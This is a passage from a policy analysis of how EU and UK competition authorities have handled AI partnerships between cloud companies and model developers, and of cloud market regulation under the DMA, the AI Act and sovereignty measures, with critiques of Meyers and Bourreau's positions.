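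The European Commission can still review a small deal if a national authority has the power to call it in and refers it. Italy used such a power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court. Whether the Commission can examine a small AI deal therefore depends partly on which countries have these powers and choose to use them, which makes review less predictable than Meyers wants.

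### What the authorities decided

| Deal | Authority and date | Outcome | Did it assess harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/Mistral | CMA, May 2024 | No material influence | No |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | No lasting control | No |
| Microsoft/Inflection | CMA, September 2024 | A merger, but cleared | Yes |
| Microsoft/Inflection | European Commission, September 2024 | Closed after states withdrew referrals | No |
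| Amazon/Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | Failed both size tests | No |
| Google/Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | No material influence | No |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | Influence, but no new control | No |

In the July 2025 report, Meyers and Bourreau write that authorities examining the partnerships tended to find that most were non-exclusive and did not significantly limit developers' freedom to innovate. Two outcomes in the table give this finding some support. If Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral, and Google none over Anthropic, those developers were probably free to make their own decisions. The Amazon decision shows only that Anthropic's UK business was too small for the partnership to qualify for review.

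The CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI is evidence against them. The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI, and Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019. Microsoft's control of computing power let it put significant pressure on OpenAI, which had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI also discussed collaborating with a developer of software that competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead.

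OpenAI did keep some freedom. It found new investors, made a deal with Apple and launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competes for Microsoft's business customers. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's commercial policy but not determine it. Even so, the evidence of Microsoft's influence is hard to reconcile with the June paper's statement that there was "no compelling evidence" that hyperscalers influenced developers' plans. The CMA published its full decision about two months before that paper. Both 2025 papers list the authorities' findings in a note but omit this decision.

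The CMA could not examine whether Microsoft's influence over OpenAI harmed competition, because it had not investigated when Microsoft acquired that influence in 2019. AI was then at a much earlier stage, and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. The CMA decided that Microsoft's further $10 billion investment in January 2023 did not change its level of influence, and by then it was too late to review the influence acquired in 2019. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

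The CMA thought this might have happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed to take him back four days later. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to leave. The CMA concluded that Microsoft influenced these events but did not drive them, since most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign.

The partnership also changed during the investigation. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board and gave it up in July 2024. In January 2025 it replaced its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. This change did not cover OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The CMA relied particularly on OpenAI's reduced dependence when it decided that Microsoft did not have control, so an earlier decision might have gone the other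 way. Scrutiny may also have encouraged the companies to loosen their terms. If so, the decision is poor evidence that the original terms were harmless.

The CMA announced its decision on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI one day after launching the formal inquiry. The timing is less suspicious than it sounds, because the CMA had first asked for comments 15 months earlier, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported suggestions that government pressure to promote growth had influenced the CMA, but the missed deadline explains the result better.

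Inflection is the only case in which an authority examined the effects on competition. The CMA treated the hiring of a team and its know-how as a merger, which closes an obvious loophole. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor in chatbots or foundation models. Meyers and Bourreau also see little evidence that such hires have damaged competition, given how many developers remain independent.

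That is fair for Inflection alone. But within six months in 2024, Amazon also hired the chief executive of Adept, and Google brought back the founder of Character.AI in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. If regulators consider only whether each small developer matters on its own, they could approve all of these deals and miss their combined effect.

### Terms that can restrict a developer

The FTC staff report gives a valuable account of the partnership contracts, but it cannot settle whether partnerships are harmful either. It covers only three partnerships, relies on information from the companies involved, and leaves the effects on competition to future work. Its findings were also politically contested. Two of the five commissioners supported its release only in part, as the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) explains. Ferguson became the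 agency's chairman days later, and Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) describes the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

Minimum spending commitments are the least clear-cut of the partnership terms the paper describes. Cloud companies say these commitments give them the predictable revenue they need to plan infrastructure. Meyers and Bourreau accept that a commitment can make switching harder, but they want authorities to examine each contract. They note that Anthropic had large commitments to both Amazon and Google.

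The effect of a spending commitment depends on how much of a developer's computing budget it takes up. Anthropic's promise to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years averages $800 million a year. That would be 80 per cent of a $1 billion annual budget, leaving little for other cloud providers, but only 8 per cent of a $10 billion budget. A fixed commitment therefore restricts a fast-growing developer less each year, and is most dangerous for one that grows more slowly than it expected.

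Cloud companies' access to sensitive information is a more serious problem for Meyers and Bourreau's positive view of partnerships. According to the FTC, one cloud company could see its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Most large cloud companies also build models, so the developer may be helping a competitor catch up. In the short run, this can strengthen competition by producing another good model. It can also make a developer less willing to invest in ideas that its backer will see early. Meyers and Bourreau worry about the same loss of incentive when a law forces companies to share data.

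Some forms of exclusivity are easy to overlook. Under at least one of the partnerships, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud, or offer customers a substantially better model directly. Under such a contract, the developer can use other clouds but cannot use its best product to draw customers away from its partner.

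Partnerships can also affect developers outside them. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. FTC staff suggested that a cloud company with a stake in one developer might have reason to limit the computing power available to others. They did not establish that any had done so, and a general shortage of chips could also explain why the start-ups could not be served.

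In its June 2024 opinion, as summarised by Meyers and Bourreau, France's competition authority took a position between theirs and that of the FTC staff. It agreed that partnerships are not a problem in themselves and that they give start-ups money and technology they might not otherwise get. But it warned about exclusivity clauses, partners that compete with each other, and investors learning about competitors that use the developer's technology. It also saw a risk when one large company backs several competing developers, or when several large competitors back the same one.

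### Exclusivity and independence since 2025

Meyers and Bourreau recommend that authorities monitor partnerships, particularly for exclusivity clauses, rather than block the deals as such. This is sensible because a ban would cut off funding that few other investors could match, and an exclusivity clause can be removed without undoing the investment. But their focus is slightly too narrow, because it could miss the access to information and the release conditions that FTC staff found.

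The authors are also too confident that existing law lets authorities monitor these deals. They cite the Digital Markets Act, which requires designated gatekeepers to report planned acquisitions. That duty uses the Merger Regulation's definition of a merger, so it doesn't cover a partnership that brings no lasting control. The Commission would have to rely on the ordinary rules against restrictive agreements and abuse of dominance. It did so in June 2024, when it asked Microsoft and OpenAI about their exclusivity clauses after finding that Microsoft had not gained control. The review of the EU's merger guidelines that began in May 2025 won't fill the gap. Guidelines can change how the Commission weighs innovation and investment in a merger, but the Regulation determines which deals it can review.

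Most of OpenAI's exclusivity with Microsoft has since ended through negotiation. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the new for-profit company and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and its API remained exclusive to Microsoft's cloud. Within a week, OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. In April 2026, Microsoft accepted a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through other clouds.

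Anthropic also added backers in November 2025, when Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Mistral's largest new investor, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, is outside the cloud industry.

These developers have become more independent of any single cloud company, as Meyers expected. OpenAI is the most striking example, because in 2023 it needed Microsoft's consent to buy computing power elsewhere. The developers have gained much less independence from the large technology companies as a group. All three hyperscalers now have a financial interest in Anthropic, and two of them have one in OpenAI. Meyers argued in 2024 that such overlapping partnerships could be a healthy sign that developers were keeping their options open. The French authority, however, warned about this overlap.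 Removing exclusivity clauses makes it more likely, because a developer free to work with every cloud company can also take money from all of them.

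## Competition law or rules set in advance

Merger control reached few of the AI partnerships, so authorities have two other tools. With ex post enforcement, they examine particular conduct after it occurs and act if it does harm, usually under the ban on abusing a dominant position. Ex ante rules bind firms in advance, without proof of harm in each case. Meyers and Bourreau would leave most problems in AI to ex post enforcement and keep ex ante rules few and narrow.

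### Acting too late or too early

A market can become closed to competitors while an authority is still building its case. The European Commission began investigating in November 2010 whether Google favoured its own shopping service in search results. It fined Google in June 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024. Google dominated search throughout. Meyers and Bourreau accept that authorities acted too late in some older digital markets.

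The harm from acting early is harder to see. A rule can take away the profit that would have justified a risky investment, or stop a firm from adding AI to a product people already use. Meyers warned in 2024 that overzealous limits might persuade large firms that "quiet co-existence is a safer path", the outcome he most wants to avoid.

Simple arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a market has a probability *p* of closing without early intervention, a closed market does harm *L*, and an unnecessary early rule does harm *C*. If the rule would reliably keep the market open, acting early is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*L* + *C*). If a closed market does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary rule, any chance of closure above 10 per cent justifies acting early. Real rules often fail, so the chance of closure must be higher than this to justify one.

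To win the argument, Meyers and Bourreau need to show that consolidation is unlikely, and also that either early rules do harm or late remedies work. They make a decent case that early rules can discourage investment and useful discounts, but they say little about whether a late remedy could reopen a closed market.

### Which tool for which problem

How much harm a mistaken rule does depends on what it requires. Making a cloud company publish its data formats does little harm even if nobody uses them, whereas forbidding Google to put Gemini into its search engine could harm users a good deal. Meyers and Bourreau sort the problems in roughly this way. They see a role for setting rules in advance on technical barriers to switching cloud providers, which are hard to address through competition law.

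They prefer ex post enforcement for three practices of firms that work at several layers of the supply chain:

- Self-preferencing means treating one's own service better than a competitor's, for example by giving one's own model the best place in a catalogue of models.
- Tying means selling one product only together with another.
- Integration means building an AI feature into an existing product without giving other developers the same opportunity.

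All of these can hurt rival developers without hurting competition. A cloud company gains little by favouring its own model if customers can easily use another catalogue, including an independent one such as Hugging Face. Bundling can persuade people to try a feature they would not have bought. Meyers and Bourreau also doubt that every built-in feature has a separate market, and compare such features to the cameras built into phones. However, phone cameras destroyed most of the market for cheap standalone cameras. That was fine for consumers, but it would worry anyone who sells a standalone AI assistant.

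They think access to data also calls for enforcement after the fact. France's competition authority fears that the owner of important data could refuse access, sign exclusive deals, bid up prices beyond what small developers can pay, or use privacy law as an excuse to keep competitors out. Microsoft reportedly threatened in 2023 to cut off customers that used its search index to build AI tools.

Meyers and Bourreau object that a general duty to share data would cover both too little and too much. The DMA makes designated search engines share data on queries and clicks, and the Data Act covers data from connected devices. A legal publisher might own the only database that a specialised model needs and fall under neither law. A much broader duty would include data that competitors could collect themselves, and firms would have less reason to collect it. Meyers and Bourreau would have an authority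 ask whether the owner is dominant, whether the data is indispensable, whether the owner has a legitimate reason to withhold it, and what effect withholding it has. These are the right questions, but answering them may take so long that a start-up runs out of money first.

They make an exception for a user's chatbot history, where they think a duty of portability might be justified. They compare this duty to the right to take personal data to another service under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They would still prefer the industry to design the tools, since a rule written now might make fast-changing services too alike. But the leading service has little reason to cooperate, and the GDPR only partly solves this, because it gives businesses no such right and may not cover what a service has inferred about a user. A legal duty that applied only if the industry missed a deadline would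 keep most of the flexibility they want.

### Microsoft, Bing and Office

Meyers prefers to judge cases individually because the same conduct can challenge one dominant firm and protect another. For example, Microsoft used Windows to promote its AI-powered Bing. This looks like textbook leveraging, where a firm uses its strength in one market to win another, but a rule against it would have protected Google, which is far stronger in search.

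Microsoft also built AI into Office, where it is the incumbent. The new features could make Office, which many businesses already depend on, even harder to leave. They also give Microsoft's assistant a route to customers that an independent chatbot lacks.

Meyers complained in 2024 that authorities had given little guidance on when integration helps competition. His examples suggest a workable test of asking who dominates the market the firm is trying to win. Google dominates search, so integration with Bing deserves some patience. The test is less useful for Office, because nobody yet dominates the market for workplace AI assistants, and by the time somebody does it may be too late to act.

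Office is also a discouraging precedent for enforcing competition law after the fact. The messaging company Slack complained to the Commission in July 2020 that Microsoft was tying its Teams software to Office. Meyers and Springford took Microsoft's 2023 offer to separate the products as a sign that it would adjust its business model. The Commission found the changes insufficient, and Microsoft's commitments became binding only in September 2025, by which time Teams had far more users than Slack.

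### Why the DMA fits AI poorly

The DMA applies to ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants and cloud computing. A company that provides one automatically becomes a gatekeeper if it meets certain size thresholds, including 45 million monthly end users in the EU. The Commission can also designate a smaller service after an investigation. AI models are not on the list, but the law can cover AI that is part of a listed service. An AI agent might also count as a virtual assistant.

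When Meyers and Bourreau wrote in July 2025, the Commission had not designated any cloud service under the DMA. They thought designation would achieve little. The DMA's duty to give business users fair access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. Its ban on self-preferencing in rankings protects businesses that reach consumers through a platform, but usually only businesses use a cloud company's model catalogue. The French authority thought that the DMA did not deal well with lock-in and that updating its obligations would be slow.

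A DMA rule that the authors do not discuss could matter more. It bars gatekeepers from using non-public data from their business customers to compete with them. Hyperscalers host developers whose models compete with their own, so the rule addresses a real conflict of interest. But it may not cover everything a cloud company learns as an investor.

Meyers and Bourreau see some merit in reconsidering how the DMA applies to cloud and AI. They think any extension should mainly prevent incumbents from using cloud and AI to entrench themselves further. In their view, the law suits markets where entrenchment is clear and both static and dynamic competition are weak. This demanding condition protects young markets from clumsy rules, but a sector can meet it only once innovation has already slowed, so authorities would usually act after the damage is done.

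### The case for earlier rules

Meyers and Bourreau reported in 2025 that the French, German and Dutch governments were preparing a joint proposal to make the DMA cover cloud and AI more fully. Campaigners also want this. Max von Thun, who runs the Open Markets Institute's European arm, accused Amazon and Microsoft in the institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* of trapping their customers, shutting out rivals and overcharging Europe's companies and public authorities.

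The main strength of the case for rules set in advance is timing. A competition investigation starts after the conduct and has to define the market, establish dominance and show the conduct's effects, while customers keep building their businesses around the product. With rules set in advance, a start-up also doesn't have to complain about the company that supplies its computing power.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, is also concerned about the concentration of power through AI, and in 2024 it offered up to $4 million in grants for work on reducing it. If control of advanced AI brought political power, a fine ten years later would be a poor remedy. But the DMA does not suit that problem well, since it regulates how platforms treat users and competitors rather than who controls a powerful technology.

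Amazon argues the opposite. ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks deterring European investment and innovation* reports that the company objected to the Commission's plans for its cloud for much the same reasons that Meyers and Bourreau give for caution.

### The tools in use since 2025

Recent cases allow a rough comparison of speed.

| Case | Tool | Start | First major result | Time taken |
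|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's shopping service | EU competition law | November 2010 | Fine, June 2017 | 6 years 7 months |
| Microsoft Teams | EU competition law | Complaint, July 2020 | Binding commitments, September 2025 | 5 years 2 months |
| UK cloud market | CMA market investigation | October 2023 | Findings without binding remedies, July 2025 | 1 year 9 months |
| Amazon and Microsoft clouds | DMA | November 2025 | Designation, December 2026 | 1 year 1 month |
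| WhatsApp and rival chatbots | EU competition law, interim measures | December 2025 | Preliminary findings, February 2026 | 2 months |

Preliminary findings are much easier to reach than a fine, so the results are not equivalent. The DMA is clearly faster than a traditional competition case, but it isn't immediate. Amazon and Microsoft have another six months to comply.

The WhatsApp case is the best recent evidence for ex post enforcement. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would bar general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp's business tools from 15 January 2026, while its own Meta AI stayed in the app. The Commission opened a case in December and told Meta in February that it intended to impose interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent serious harm during an investigation. Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta to suspend the terms there.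 In March Meta offered rival chatbots paid access in Europe for a year, a limited concession because a high enough fee can keep competitors out as effectively as a ban.

WhatsApp was already subject to the DMA, yet the Commission turned to competition law. The DMA's rules on messaging services let users of different apps contact each other but do not guarantee access for chatbots. As Meyers and Bourreau would expect, a general law could deal with conduct that a detailed list of duties had missed. But the Commission rarely uses interim measures. Those it imposed on the chip maker Broadcom in 2019 were its first in 18 years. The WhatsApp case supports Meyers and Bourreau's preference only if authorities are willing to use such measures routinely.

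The cloud investigations are more awkward for them. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced three investigations. Two concerned whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure under the DMA even though they missed its size tests. Seven months later, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gave reasons for designating both. In the Commission's preliminary view, both clouds had led the market for years, switching was expensive, and their investment seemed to have far outpaced their competitors'. AI tools and partnerships had also become decisive in customers' choice of cloud, and the two companies appeared to keep a large share of the extra demand that AI created.

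On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated both services, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla*. The investigations did not cover Google, the third hyperscaler.

Meyers and Bourreau treat heavy investment as a sign of dynamic competition, while the Commission counts investment that competitors cannot match as evidence of entrenchment. Both can be right, since a firm may invest heavily because it fears its rivals, and most of those rivals may still be unable to match it. The Commission's findings on AI demand also weaken Meyers and Bourreau's case for treating accelerated compute as separate from the general cloud market. If customers choose a cloud provider partly for its AI and then stay, problems in one market will spread to the other.

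The authors may still be right that the DMA's current duties are a poor fit. The Commission is examining that question in its third investigation, with a report due around May 2027. It could then update the obligations without a new law. Adding AI models as a new category would be a bigger step. In 2025 the Commission asked for views on AI in its regular review of the DMA, but the cloud designations rely on the existing law.

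The UK has a more flexible tool, which lets the CMA give a company "strategic market status" and then write rules for that company. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry found that competition in cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched each year. The inquiry also found that Microsoft harmed competition by charging more for some of its software when customers ran it on competing clouds. It recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies strategic market status. In March 2026 the CMA instead obtained voluntary changes from both on interoperability and the fees for moving data out of their clouds, and announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software.

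This approach comes close to what Meyers and Bourreau say they want, because the CMA can tailor a rule to one company and must consider its benefits to users. But this flexibility can also mean delay. Nearly two and a half years after the inquiry began, UK cloud customers had promises from their suppliers but no binding rules.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a safety and rights law. It does not limit market power, so a company with 90 per cent of a market could comply with it in full. It is relevant to competition only because it affects which firms customers trust and how much it costs to compete.

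Meyers and Springford argued in 2023 that binding rules could help small developers. Voluntary promises depend on trust, so they favour companies with established reputations, whereas everyone has to obey a law. But compliance costs don't shrink in proportion to a firm's size. A hypothetical cost of €500,000 a year would consume 10 per cent of revenue at a start-up that earns €5 million and 0.05 per cent at a company that earns €1 billion.

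Meyers has wavered on how serious this is. In May 2024 he credited the AI Act's drafters with avoiding rules that would be disproportionately hard on small AI firms. A year later he and Bourreau listed the Act among the possible barriers to such firms. The final law burdens them less than his later warning suggests, since it reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for the most powerful ones, which few small firms can afford to train. His concern is more convincing when applied to the AI Act, the GDPR and other digital laws together, because a large company has a legal department to work out how the laws overlap.

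### Sovereignty measures

"Sovereignty" measures aim to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Meyers and Bourreau argue that these measures can increase competition if they help new European suppliers grow or encourage customers to value a diverse supply chain, but are likely to reduce it if they mainly shut out existing foreign suppliers.

Political pressure for such measures has grown. Meyers (2026), in *Can digital sovereignty and European competitiveness be aligned?*, attributed the shift from growth to economic security to Donald Trump's re-election and his antagonistic approach to Europe. In June 2026, the US government temporarily stopped Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its most advanced models.

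The Commission responded to Europe's dependence with the Tech Sovereignty Package, whose centrepiece is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Governments would assign an "assurance level" to each public activity that uses the cloud, and the most sensitive work would require a provider free of foreign control. The Commission expects this to exclude non-EU companies from between 1 and 10 per cent of government cloud contracts. In *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (July 2026), Meyers approves of the focus on public contracts, because private firms could become less competitive if they were forced to buy inferior European services.

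He doubts that the Act would help European cloud companies much. Their share of their home market has fallen from nearly 30 per cent in 2017 to about half that. The Commission's recent purchase of sovereign cloud services was worth €180 million, less than 2 per cent of the €10.8 billion or more that member states have committed to the large American providers. National governments might also favour domestic suppliers, leaving each supplier too small to compete across Europe.

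The rules could even help the companies they are meant to restrain. To win the most sensitive contracts, a European provider would have to show that no foreign company or country controls the development of its software, and few could do that without a lot of work. The American companies already sell "sovereign" versions of their clouds and have the money to meet the requirements for most other contracts. Meyers sees the same problem of scale in the AI Act, but his evidence is stronger here.

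Other parts of the package are easier to defend on competition grounds. The proposals include zones where data centres would get permits within 12 months, according to the Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard. Meyers and Bourreau had warned that slow planning protects companies that already own data centres. Faster permits would help new companies enter the market, although hyperscalers would presumably use them too.

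The Anthropic episode also exposes a gap in Meyers's case for rivalry among large firms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can compete fiercely on price and quality, but a single order from the US government could restrict all three. To address this, Meyers proposes that Europe develop technologies the rest of the world cannot do without, so that an American government would have to consider how Europe might respond. That would take years, and a European hospital that lost access to its cloud services in the meantime would need another supplier.
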